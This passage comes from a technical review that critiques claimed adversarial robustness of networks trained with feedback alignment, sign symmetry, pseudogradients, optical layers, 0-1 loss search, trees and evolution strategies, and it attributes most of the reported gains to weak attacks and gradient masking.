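Akrout trained LeNet, a small image network, with backpropagation and with feedback alignment. He attacked both versions with FGSM and two ten-step iterative variants of it. On MNIST, he reported 98% accuracy under attack for the feedback-alignment network and 0.03% for the backpropagation network. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the feedback-alignment network also lost accuracy, though more slowly than the backpropagation network. Akrout concluded that feedback alignment can provide "actual robustness".

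But Akrout attacked the feedback-alignment network using an input gradient computed with feedback alignment, so the attack used B. In the small example above, the attacker would calculate slopes of (0.8, 0.5) for the score. The second slope has the wrong sign, so FGSM with ε = 0.15 would return (0.35, 0.25), which is still in class A, and miss the adversarial example at (0.35, 0.55).

Akrout's results at large budgets show that the attack failed. Accuracy on MNIST stayed at about 97% even when he raised ε to 1. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that budget lets an attacker replace the whole image, for example by turning a 3 into a 7. Even random shifts of that size would normally destroy a digit, so the attack probably either left the images almost unchanged or pushed them towards the right answer.

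Adversarial examples that Akrout made on the ordinary network did fool the feedback-alignment network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so that network had adversarial examples that the attack through B did not find.

A rough gradient is often enough for an attack, as the query attacks show. But NES draws new random directions at each step, so its errors tend to cancel out. B stays fixed, so an attacker who uses it may repeat much the same error at every step.

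This differs slightly from the sign function and the ripple, which changed the classifier's input gradient. Here the input gradient is intact, but the attacker's program computes something else.

### A benchmark of five training rules

*Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) compared all five rules with backpropagation. The table shows the share of unaltered test images each network misclassified.

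| Training rule | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.91% | 10.01% | 30.39% |
| Feedback alignment | 1.70% | 29.59% | 85.25% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 1.61% | 32.16% | 82.45% |
| Sign symmetry, uniform | 0.94% | 10.59% | 34.97% |
| Sign symmetry, fixed random magnitude | 0.97% | 11.22% | 36.50% |
| Sign symmetry, batchwise random magnitude | 0.91% | 11.08% | 37.21% |

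The CIFAR-10 figures are for networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the error of direct feedback alignment rose to 45.94%. Both rules that use purely random matrices are close to useless on ImageNet, while sign symmetry lowers accuracy by only a few points.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout then attacked the ResNet-20 networks with FGSM and three versions of PGD, with budgets of up to 0.1. The networks trained with feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment lost little accuracy. Those trained using sign symmetry with random magnitudes lost more, those trained with uniform sign symmetry lost more still, and the ordinary network lost accuracy fastest. The further a rule departs from the exact gradient, the less accuracy its network lost. One would expect this order if the attacks used gradients from each rule's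 own backward pass, and Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout suggest that noise in these gradients makes the attacks less effective.

The figures are also implausibly good. A budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Even the adversarially trained network described earlier got fewer than a quarter of images right at 16/255. A network with about 70% clean accuracy and no adversarial training is very unlikely to do better at a larger budget.

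Two attacks that use only the network's outputs, each tested on 500 images, gave conflicting results. Square attack can change every pixel, but only slightly, and none of the inexact rules helped against it. The few-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search to choose one to five pixels, which it can change by any amount. Networks trained with feedback alignment or sign symmetry resisted this attack better than those trained with backpropagation.

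The few-pixel attack doesn't use a backward pass, so the wrong backward pass cannot explain its result. The inexact rules may have produced networks that depend less on individual pixels, or the search may have found their weak pixels less often. In either case, the result doesn't support the much larger advantage in the white-box tests, because an L∞ attacker can change every pixel, and the networks showed no such advantage against Square attack.

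### Fine-tuning with sign symmetry

Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) put sign symmetry to a more practical use in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet by backpropagation, added a new output layer, and fine-tuned all the weights with a sign-symmetry rule. This avoids the hardest part of training, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

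Under FGSM and PGD, the sign-symmetry networks were up to 71.88 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ones. The perturbation budgets went up to 0.5, and PGD took only five steps, each a third of the budget. Berriche and colleagues say they chose settings for speed over attack strength. They attribute the robustness to approximate gradients, which make the exact gradient harder for an attacker to use. That explanation doesn't imply that the networks have fewer adversarial examples.

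They also tested image retrieval, where a network finds pictures similar to a given one. On ImageNet at an attack budget of 0.5, the average precision was about 12% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 40% after sign-symmetry fine-tuning. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this budget lets an attacker turn every picture the same flat grey. No retrieval system could reach 40% average precision on such pictures, so the attacks must have been far from the strongest possible.

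The advantage disappeared under Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which use only the predicted label. The table averages the published accuracies over three network designs and three datasets.

| Fine-tuning rule | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 27.4% | 28.1% |
| Sign symmetry, uniform | 22.2% | 26.0% |
| Sign symmetry, fixed random magnitude | 28.8% | 25.0% |
| Sign symmetry, batchwise random magnitude | 27.1% | 20.8% |

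Berriche and colleagues had expected this, because such attacks don't depend on how a network was trained. In their view, the comparison confirms that sign symmetry protects specifically against gradient-based attacks. But an attacker can choose which attack to use, so a network that loses most of its accuracy under a label-only attack isn't robust.

The published accuracies may come from very few images. The paper lists 5,000 test images per dataset for the attacks, which would let accuracy change in steps of 0.02 percentage points. But nearly every accuracy in its classification tables is a rounded multiple of 1/32, such as 6.25% or 90.62%, and the 71.88-point gap is 23/32. This suggests, although the paper does not say so, that each figure comes from a single batch of 32 images, the batch size used for most of the fine-tuning. One image would then change the accuracy by about three percentage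 points, and the standard error could be as high as nine points.

Other figures fit this inference. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 53.12% on the MS COCO photographs without an attack and 68.7% under Boundary Attack, although an attack cannot make a network more accurate on the same images. A gap of 71.88 points is still too large to be sampling error, but the label-only comparison may be too noisy to show a modest difference in either direction.

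### An attack with the corrected gradient

Berriche and colleagues argue that existing white-box attacks are designed for networks trained with backpropagation, and that a fair comparison needs attacks tailored to the other learning rules. They are right that their tests cannot settle the question. A tailored attack is simple in this case, because the attacker only has to put the transposed weights back into the backward pass.

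Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, did this for feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and a third rule that gives each layer its own loss. Their attack has three steps:

1. The attacker builds a second network with the same layout as the target.
2. The attacker copies the target's weights into it.
3. The attacker computes the input gradient of the copy by ordinary backpropagation and uses it in FGSM or PGD.

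Lin and Sengupta tested ordinary networks and spiking networks, whose units send on/off pulses over time. When the attacks used the random feedback matrices, the networks trained with the three rules appeared more robust than those trained by backpropagation. They report that attacks through the copy were significantly stronger on every dataset, for both kinds of network.

They describe this as a transfer attack, but an ordinary network and its copy have the same weights and compute the same function. The copy's gradient is therefore the target's exact input gradient. Spiking networks still need a surrogate gradient for their on/off pulses.

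The stronger attack shows that tests through B overstate robustness, but not that feedback alignment has no effect on robustness. Showing that would require comparing networks of similar clean accuracy under the same corrected attack. Sign symmetry was not among the three rules, but copying the weights would work the same way for it.

*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) describes another brain-inspired learning rule and reports stable accuracy under PGD up to a perturbation of 0.1. As with the earlier rules, this result is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack followed the network's exact gradient.

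### Units trained with pseudogradients

Another way to train with inexact gradients is to keep the real weights in the backward pass and change the derivatives. De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, did this for a new kind of unit, which compares its input x with a stored point w:

output = exp( −max over i of ( uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ) )² )

The numbers uᵢ set how much each input matters. The output is close to 1 only if every important input is close to its stored value.

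This design gives a reason to expect some real robustness. In a linear unit, an attacker can add up the effects of many small changes, but in this unit only the largest scaled difference affects the output. With u at its upper limit of 3, moving one input by 0.3 from its stored value lowers the output by 0.56, and moving the other 783 inputs by the same amount has no further effect.

The units are hard to train because they respond very little when the input is far from the stored point. If z is the squared difference in the formula, the derivative of e⁻ᶻ is −e⁻ᶻ, which is about −0.0001 at z = 9. De Alfaro replaced this derivative during training with −1/√(1+z), which is −0.32 at z = 9. He also changed the derivative of the maximum so that inputs close to the largest one receive part of the error signal. He calls the result a pseudogradient. Training with it raised one network's MNIST accuracy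 from 86.35% to 96.79%.

The next table compares three networks of the same size, none of them adversarially trained, under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. ReLU and sigmoid are two standard activation functions.

| Units | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% |
| De Alfaro's units | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% |

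The version of PGD used here was clearly weak, despite 100 steps and 20 random starts. It left the ordinary ReLU network with 67.40% accuracy, while a single step of FGSM, which should be a weaker attack than PGD, left it with 1.98%. De Alfaro suggests that this is because his version of PGD moved pixels in proportion to the gradient, which concentrates the change on a few of them, while FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. The new units' 93.32% accuracy under PGD is therefore little evidence of how they would perform against a well-tuned attack.

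The two FGSM attacks worked well on the ordinary networks but failed on the new units. De Alfaro thinks the attacks probably failed because the gradient near a valid image gives little information about where adversarial examples lie, which would mean that the units mask their gradients.

De Alfaro doesn't state whether the attacks followed the true gradient or the pseudogradient. His program builds the altered derivatives into the units, so an attack that used the same code would follow the pseudogradient by default. The pseudogradient could help the attacker because it stays large where the true gradient almost vanishes. It could serve as a surrogate gradient in BPDA. A good test would try both gradients and add a query attack such as Square, but De Alfaro reports no query or transfer attacks.

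### A hidden matrix in optical hardware

Feedback alignment also allows a developer to train a network that contains a layer whose weights nobody knows. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, placed such a layer in an image network. The layer is an optical processor that sends light through a scattering material and measures

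y = |Ux|²

The input x consists of zeros and ones, and U is a fixed random matrix determined by the material. Backpropagation through the layer would require U, so Cappelli and colleagues trained the layer below with a random projection of the output error, as in direct feedback alignment. They used ordinary backpropagation for the layers further down.

Their white-box attacks also avoided U. One used the same random projection as the training. The other was a form of BPDA that replaced the conversion to zeros and ones with a smooth function, and U with a different random matrix. Under PGD, the network was 20 to 40 points more accurate than an ordinary one. This result shows only how well the defence works while U stays secret.

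One advantage of the defence is that the operator can replace U, like a cryptographic key, even if an attacker has seen the rest of the network. This requires changing the wavelength of the light and then fine-tuning the classifier. But an attacker with direct access to the processor can estimate U. Cappelli and colleagues report that this takes 72 minutes for a relative error of 32%, or 19 hours for 8%, for a matrix with about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs. The layer in their white-box tests had only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, so by their scaling rule an attacker could estimate its matrix to within 8% in about three minutes.

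In a follow-up, *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) tested attackers who know part of the matrix. They added the optical layer to nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and ran AutoAttack's four attacks with a random substitute for U. All nine networks appeared more robust with the layer. They did not use direct feedback alignment to compute the attacks, citing Akrout's result as evidence that this produces weak adversarial examples, which is a better interpretation of that result than Akrout's own.

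They then gave the attacker a mixture of the true matrix and a random matrix R:

U′ = αU + (1 − α)R

Cappelli and colleagues varied α and the share of columns to which the formula applied. Accuracy fell sharply once the attacker's knowledge of U passed a threshold, and in this idealised test even crude knowledge was enough to pass it. They argue that real estimation methods stay below the threshold, because the matrix these methods find reproduces the processor's outputs but is not U itself.

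An attacker's matrix can differ greatly from U and still be all the attacker needs, so a large difference may be less reassuring than it sounds. Multiplying a row of U by a complex number of magnitude 1 changes the matrix but not |Ux|². An attacker who replaced the whole layer with the changed matrix, in both the forward and backward calculations, would therefore get the same gradient as from U.

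Query attacks don't require U. In the first optical study, the strongest attack could make up to 15,000 queries per image, with a budget of 8/256. It succeeded on every image that the ordinary networks had classified correctly. Against networks with a simulated optical layer, it succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Cappelli and colleagues removed parts of the defence to see which ones helped. Training with direct feedback alignment alone gave no protection against attacks that estimate the gradient from queries. This did not surprise them, because they regard the method as backpropagation with some added noise. Most of the protection came from combining the conversion to zeros and ones with the random matrix. They explain that the conversion makes the loss harder to search but does not necessarily remove adversarial examples.

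The training method did help against transfer attacks. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled a network trained with direct feedback alignment less often, even without the optical layer. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that ordinary training and direct feedback alignment lead to different features. This is some evidence for the stronger argument that another training method can find a different solution. However, an attacker could also train the substitute network with direct feedback alignment, and Cappelli and colleagues did not test this.

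The networks in the follow-up study also resisted Square attack better than the original ones. Retraining an ordinary output layer from scratch on unaltered images gave the same improvement, so no part of the optical defence was responsible, and the effect is unexplained.

Other analog hardware has had similar problems. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with neural networks on analog memory chips, which don't reproduce a digital network's calculations exactly. It reports that the chips made the networks substantially more robust against attackers who didn't know about the hardware. Attackers who could run their attacks on the chips themselves removed much of that gain.

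## Networks trained without gradients

Networks trained entirely by search are the best test of the stronger argument, that another training method might find less fragile weights than gradient descent does. But developers usually use search to train on/off units, so most studies change both the units and the training method. If such a network resists PGD, the search may have found better weights, or the units may only have hidden the gradient.

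### Sign units and the 0-1 loss

Most of the evidence comes from one group at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Its basic network has a single hidden layer, usually of 20 units, and each unit outputs only the sign of its sum, +1 or −1. Training minimises the 0-1 loss, which is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong:

(1/2n) Σ [ 1 − sign( yᵢ ( wᵀ sign(Wᵀxᵢ + W₀) + w₀ ) ) ]

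Here yᵢ is the correct class, +1 or −1. W and W₀ are the weights and thresholds of the hidden units, and w and w₀ are those of the output. A correct answer adds 0 to the sum and a wrong one adds 2, so dividing by 2n gives the error rate.

Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, chose the 0-1 loss because outliers affect it less than the hinge loss, a common alternative. The hinge loss for an example with label y (1 or −1) and score s is max(0, 1 − ys). An example with a score of 9 on the wrong side has a loss of 10, as much as ten examples exactly on the boundary, so a single outlier can pull the boundary towards itself. The 0-1 loss counts that outlier as one mistake, however far it is from the boundary. Xue and colleagues expected the two losses to produce different boundaries, and adversarial examples made for one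 boundary to fail against the other.

The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, since a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. The group therefore trains by stochastic coordinate descent:

1. The developer draws all the weights at random.
2. In each round, the developer draws a random 75% of the training data and starts with the output unit.
3. The developer picks some of that unit's weights at random and tries changing each one, on its own, by a fixed step such as 0.17.
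4. For each trial change, the developer tests thresholds halfway between neighbouring scores and notes the lowest number of mistakes.
5. The developer keeps the change that removes the most mistakes, then does the same for one randomly chosen hidden unit.
6. After each round, the developer measures the loss on all the training data and saves the weights if they are the best so far.

Suppose four examples have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 and belong to classes B, A, B and A. Even the best threshold misclassifies one of them. If changing one weight moves the second score to 0.5 and the third to 0.35, a threshold of 0.425 separates the classes, so the developer keeps the change. Any other threshold between 0.35 and 0.5 would work equally well. The 0-1 loss has many such ties, so searches from different random starts end with quite different weights.

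The group exploits this by training many networks and taking a majority vote. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a single sign network reached 34.3% clean accuracy, compared with 50.2% for a similar network with smooth sigmoid units. With 32 votes each, the sign ensemble reached 46.4% and the sigmoid ensemble 47.4%. These accuracies are similar, but both are low by modern standards.

### Transfer to and from sign networks

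Xue and colleagues trained four classifiers to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 0.0625 (about 16/255). Two were linear, one with the hinge loss and one with the 0-1 loss. The other two had a hidden layer, one of sigmoid units and one of sign units. All four were single networks without voting.

| Examples made on | Linear, hinge loss | Linear, 0-1 loss | Sigmoid network | Sign network |
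|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2% | 81.1% | 88.7% | 84.2% |
| Linear, hinge loss | 0% | 41.3% | 0.5% | 70.1% |
| Linear, 0-1 loss | 76% | 0.8% | 86% | 84.5% |
| Sigmoid network | 0% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 63.7% |
| Sign network | 81.7% | 80% | 88.5% | 66.9% |

Adversarial examples transferred easily between the two classifiers with ordinary losses, but much less easily to the sign network. The linear 0-1 classifier's accuracy fell to 0.8% when it was attacked directly, so the 0-1 loss alone does not protect against attacks.

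The attack in the last row was weak, which may explain why the sign network seems to do much better there. It took one hidden unit at a time, pushed the image against that unit's weights, and stopped if the class changed. It never used a surrogate gradient for the whole network. Examples made from the sigmoid network reduced accuracy to 63.7%, while this white-box attack reduced it only to 66.9%, which is one of the warning signs of a masked gradient. The gap was wider on MNIST, where accuracy was 42.3% on the sigmoid network's examples and 69.5% under the direct attack. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger white-box attack may exist.

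They also attacked ensembles through a substitute network trained on the target's outputs. After 20 rounds of training the substitute, the sign ensemble still classified 58% of the altered images of aeroplanes and cars correctly, compared with 7% for the sigmoid ensemble. The two ensembles differed little on MNIST, which they explain by saying that MNIST has few outliers, so both losses lead to similar boundaries. They caution that nothing indicates robustness to black-box attacks that need no substitute.

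### Separating the training method from the units

Xue's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks*, makes the comparison needed for the stronger argument, using four networks. Two have ReLU units and cross-entropy loss, and differ only in that one is trained with gradients and the other by stochastic coordinate descent. The other two have sign units, one trained with an approximate gradient and the other by search with 0-1 loss.

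All four have 20 hidden units and take a majority vote of eight networks. Xue trained them separately on each of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked them with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. The table shows the published results, averaged over the 45 pairs. In the "another member" column, the attacker runs PGD on one of the eight networks and tries the altered images on the other seven. The last column gives the size of the change that HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, needed for a typical image.

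| Units and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD on another member | HopSkipJump, L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, gradient | 87.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.90 |
| ReLU, search | 86.8% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 68.0% | 0.60 |
| Sign, approximate gradient | 85.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.98 |
| Sign with 0-1 loss, search | 83.2% | 44.2% | 31.4% | 76.4% | 1.05 |

The top two rows count against the stronger argument. Search gave the ReLU network a small advantage under FGSM, but the advantage disappeared under PGD. In all 45 pairs, HopSkipJump needed a smaller change to fool the search-trained network than the gradient-trained one, by a third on average. If anything, search found weights that were more fragile than those found by gradient descent.

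The search-trained ReLU network also seems to have learned much the same fragile features as the gradient-trained one. For two pairs of classes, Xue tested adversarial examples made on the gradient-trained ReLU ensemble against the other ensembles. The search-trained ReLU ensemble kept 3.7% accuracy on aeroplanes and cars and 0.2% on aeroplanes and birds, while the sign ensemble trained by search kept about 66% on both. An attacker could therefore fool the search-trained ReLU network without access to its weights, as expected under the fragile-features account. Only two pairs were tested, but the search-trained ReLU ensemble's accuracy fell almost to zero on both.

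Xue attributes the 31.4% in the bottom row to the 0-1 loss, since the other sign network had no resistance to PGD. Alternatively, the attack may have worked badly. A sign unit has a derivative of zero, so PGD must have used a surrogate gradient, but Xue does not state which. At least one surrogate works well on the weights of the network trained with an approximate gradient. The search found the other network's weights without using a surrogate, so there is less reason to expect one to work well on them.

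Even so, PGD worked on single sign networks. On images of birds and deer, each of the eight members fell to between 0% and 0.4% accuracy when attacked directly, so any robustness the ensemble has must come from the voting. When the images were made to attack one member, the others still classified 61% of them correctly on average, which suggests that an attacker has to defeat several quite different networks at once.

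An ensemble with varied members isn't necessarily robust. The search-trained ReLU networks also kept 68.0% accuracy on one another's adversarial examples, but PGD on the whole ensemble reduced its accuracy to 0.2%. With a good gradient, the attacker found changes that fooled most of the members together. The sign ensemble's members are slightly more varied, but that seems unlikely to explain the 31-point gap between the two ensembles.

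Under HopSkipJump, which does not depend on the gradient, the sign ensemble was only about 17% harder to fool than the ordinary one. The two kinds of sign network did not differ significantly. A typical successful change of 1.05 is equivalent to roughly 5/255 per pixel value, well below the 16/255 that PGD was allowed, although HopSkipJump may have changed some pixels by more. Most of the 31.4% therefore probably comes from gradient masking, with a modest real gain from sign units and voting.

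The advantage was also limited to small images. On STL-10, a similar dataset with images 96 pixels wide, the sign ensemble averaged 8.5% under PGD, compared with 7.7% for the gradient-trained ReLU ensemble and 1.6% for the search-trained ReLU ensemble.

### How far to trust the minimum distortion

Many of the group's claims rest on the smallest change that HopSkipJump can find. The size of that change is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a tight bound is hard to obtain for sign networks. Their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces, each belonging to a hidden unit. An attack can use the labels near one piece to find its direction, but not to locate a closer piece.

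HopSkipJump can greatly overestimate robustness, as it did for Xue's convolutional network with sign units, trained by an approximate gradient. It needed an average L2 change of 5.2 to fool this network, compared with 1.3 for the network with ReLU units, an apparent fourfold gain in robustness. PGD at 16/255, however, reduced the sign network's accuracy to 4.3%. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives an L2 change of 3.5, so nearly every image had an adversarial example within that distance that HopSkipJump missed.

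Xue also trained convolutional sign networks with the 0-1 loss, using search for the sign layers and backpropagation for the layers above them. HopSkipJump had to change inputs by an average of 4.8 to fool these networks, and they kept 9.0% accuracy under PGD, so the same doubt applies. Training one such network on a pair of CIFAR-10 classes took 4,285 seconds, compared with 226 seconds using backpropagation alone.

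In *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, Yang, Yang and colleagues attacked larger ensembles with HopSkipJump. Most had 100 votes, although ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, had ten. The attack took several hours per image, so they tested only five chest X-rays and five images of colorectal tissue. The table averages their results for the individual images because some of the published averages don't match those results.

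| Ensemble | Chest X-ray, L2 distance | Colorectal tissue, L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sign units, 0-1 loss, search | 12.3 | 23.1 |
| Sign units, cross-entropy loss, search | 14.8 | 29.7 |
| Sigmoid units, gradient | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| LeNet | 2.0 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.7 | 23.1 |
| Random forest | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Sign networks trained with cross-entropy had the largest average distance to an adversarial example on both the X-rays and the tissue images, so the 0-1 loss doesn't look essential here. The next largest distance came from the sigmoid network on the X-rays and from two quite different ensembles on the tissue images. On two sets of heartbeat recordings, with 58 examples in all, the sign networks again needed the largest changes. Yang and colleagues ran HopSkipJump ten times per example and kept the smallest change, which reduces the effect of unlucky runs but doesn't correct for a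 weakness in the attack itself. They report no white-box attack.

### Attacks on text

Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, tested the sign networks on text. TextFooler replaces important words in a document with similar ones until the classifier's output changes. It uses the classifier's scores but no gradients. The four datasets were IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews, short film-review sentences (MR) and news items (AG News). Each ensemble had eight votes, or eight trees for the random forest. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

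| Ensemble | IMDB | Yelp | MR | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign units, 0-1 loss, search | 82% / 51% | 85% / 54% | 74% / 14% | 99% / 93% |
| Binary network, gradient | 83.8% / 21.5% | 85% / 32.3% | 73.2% / 5.8% | 99.1% / 75.6% |
| Sigmoid units, gradient | 85% / 0% | 87.3% / 0.2% | 75% / 2.3% | 99% / 51.4% |
| Convolutional, sigmoid units | 89.2% / 0% | 94% / 1.1% | 78% / 2.8% | 96.5% / 49.1% |
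| Random forest | 76.7% / 11% | 77.7% / 7.5% | 68.1% / 2.1% | 96.7% / 72.2% |

A binary network also has on/off units but is trained with a surrogate gradient. It beat the sigmoid network on every dataset, so on/off units seem to account for part of the gain even without search. The sign networks did better still. Xue and Roshan's plausible explanation is that these networks give TextFooler only coarse scores. TextFooler needs probabilities to judge which words matter, and for the sign networks these had to come from counting votes. An ensemble with eight votes can give only nine different scores. If replacing a word flips none of the votes, the score stays the same and the query gives TextFooler no information. A label-only attack would have shown how much of the gain was due to the coarse scores, but Xue and Roshan did not run one.

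Results from Xue and Roshan's convolutional networks also suggest that the loss and sign units alone do not explain the robustness. A network with both had 0.2% accuracy on IMDB under attack, compared with 0.3% for a similar sigmoid network. Accuracy rose to 67.9% only when Xue and Roshan made the network add up the positive responses from different parts of a document instead of averaging all the responses.

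They also mention a public challenge to attack their CIFAR-10 models, which nobody had won. This is weak evidence of robustness unless we know how many capable attackers tried.

### Decision trees

Decision trees are an older kind of classifier without a useful gradient. A tree tests one input feature at a time, for example whether x₁ is above 0.42, and these tests divide the input space into boxes. The output is constant inside each box, so the gradient used by FGSM and PGD is zero there.

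An attacker can nevertheless find the exact smallest input change that fools a single decision tree. Suppose a tree outputs "class A" if x₁ is above 0.42 and x₂ is below 0.5, and "class B" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.4) is in class A. To reach class B, the attacker can lower x₁ by 0.08 or raise x₂ by 0.10, so the smallest L∞ change is 0.08. In a bigger tree, each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the attacker measures the distance to every box with a different label and takes the nearest.

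A random forest combines the votes of many trees, so an attacker must find a set of overlapping boxes, one from each tree, whose combined vote is wrong. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem with some yes/no variables, and used an existing solver. On a handwritten-digit task, they found random forests and boosted trees extremely easy to fool, even though these models were trained without backpropagation and have no input gradient.

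The same approach would suit small sign networks. A network with 20 hidden units has at most 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of +1 and −1. For each pattern that gives the wrong class, the attacker can find the smallest change to the image that produces it by solving a linear program. An ensemble of eight such networks has 160 units, too many to list every pattern, so the attacker would need a solver like the one for forests. This test could determine how robust the sign networks are, at least for the images on which the solver finishes.

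### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a network with the same calculation that an NES attack uses on an image, but applied to the weights. The developer makes many copies of the network, adds a random change σu to each copy's weights θ, and measures how well each copy performs. If F is the measure of performance and α a step size, the update is

θ ← θ + α · average of [ F(θ + σu) / σ ] · u

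The method moves the weights in the direction of the random changes made to the copies that perform well. It needs only the value of the objective F, so it works with on/off units and with objectives that have no derivative. But if F is smooth and the size of the random changes, σ, is small, the average update points along the training gradient, apart from random error. There is therefore little reason to expect different weights from those found by gradient training.

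With a larger σ, the method optimises something different, the average performance of many networks with weights randomly scattered around θ. It therefore prefers weights that still work after small random changes. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman et al., 2018) tested this on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. Adding noise to the trained weights reduced performance less in networks trained by evolution strategies than in those trained by a genetic algorithm or a gradient-based method.

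A network can become more robust to changes in its weights without becoming more robust to changes in its input. For example, the two-weight classifier with w = (2, −1.5) gives the input (0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.4. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight moves the score by about 0.064. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the score to 4, but the same noise still moves it by about 0.064. The classifier then tolerates ten times as much noise in its weights, while its decision boundary and adversarial examples stay the same.

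Lehman and colleagues added random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the most damaging change. Sharpness-aware minimisation also favours weights that tolerate small shifts, but Crawford and colleagues' network had almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget when trained with it.

Direct adversarial tests of networks trained by evolution strategies are hard to find. Developers have fine-tuned language models with this method since *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied it to models with billions of weights, but direct adversarial tests of these models are also hard to find. The models acquired most of their capabilities through backpropagation before this fine-tuning, and their layers remain differentiable.

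### Forward-forward training and evolved designs

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It is sometimes grouped with gradient-free methods because it has no backward pass. The developer shows the network an image with its correct label, then an image with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its "goodness", the sum of its squared outputs, is high for the correct pairing and low for the wrong one. To classify a new image, the developer runs the network with each possible label and picks the label with the highest total goodness.

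Each layer still uses the derivative of its own goodness with respect to its own weights. The finished network is differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate the difference in goodness between two labels to the pixels, even though the developer never did. Few strong adversarial tests of this algorithm exist. The closest evidence comes from Lin and Sengupta, who tested a different rule with a separate loss for each layer and found that attacks using the exact gradient were much stronger.

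"Neuroevolution" can mean evolving a network's weights, but it often means evolving only the design, such as the number and type of layers, and training the weights with gradient descent. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks designed by two such systems, DENSER and NSGA-Net. Iterative white-box attacks usually reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero. The exception was the DENSER network under an L2 budget, whose accuracy fell from 93.70% to 18.10%. Because gradient descent had set the weights of all the networks, any remaining robustness came from the design or data preparation, not from gradient-free training.

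## Pruning an ordinarily trained network

Unlike gradient-free training, pruning starts with a working network and permanently deletes some of its weights. Attackers can normally still use the pruned network's input gradient, so pruning's effect on robustness depends on whether the deleted weights had made the network easier to fool.

### Margins and weights

In a linear model, simple arithmetic gives the answer. The margin is the amount by which the score favours the correct class. Since an L∞ attacker can lower it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, no change can flip the class if ε is below

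safe radius = margin / sum of absolute weights

Adding 100 inputs with a weight of 0.05 each to the two-weight classifier with w = (2, −1.5) adds 5 to the sum of the absolute weights, raising it from 3.5 to 8.5. If the two large weights give an input a margin of 0.4, the effect of deleting the small weights depends on how much they add to that margin.

| Small weights add | Margin before pruning | Safe radius before | Margin after pruning | Safe radius after |
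|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.4 | 0.047 | 0.4 | 0.114 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.165 | 0.4 | 0.114 |

The small weights are individually negligible, but together they account for 59% of the change an attacker can cause. If they add nothing to the margin, perhaps because positive and negative inputs cancel out, deleting them more than doubles the safe radius. If they add 1.0, they supply 71% of the margin, and deleting them makes the input easier to misclassify. Pruning therefore helps when it removes a larger share of the weight sum than of the margin, which here means that the small weights must add less than 0.57 to the margin.

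A developer who checks only clean accuracy would miss both effects. In the bottom row, the classifier labels the input correctly before and after pruning, but the safe radius falls by 31%.

Pruning small weights helps much less under an L2 budget, where the safe radius is the margin divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Small weights add little to this sum once squared, so deleting all 100 lowers the divisor only from 2.55 to 2.50. At best, the radius rises from 0.157 to 0.160. If the small weights add 1.0 to the margin, deleting them reduces the radius from 0.549 to 0.160.

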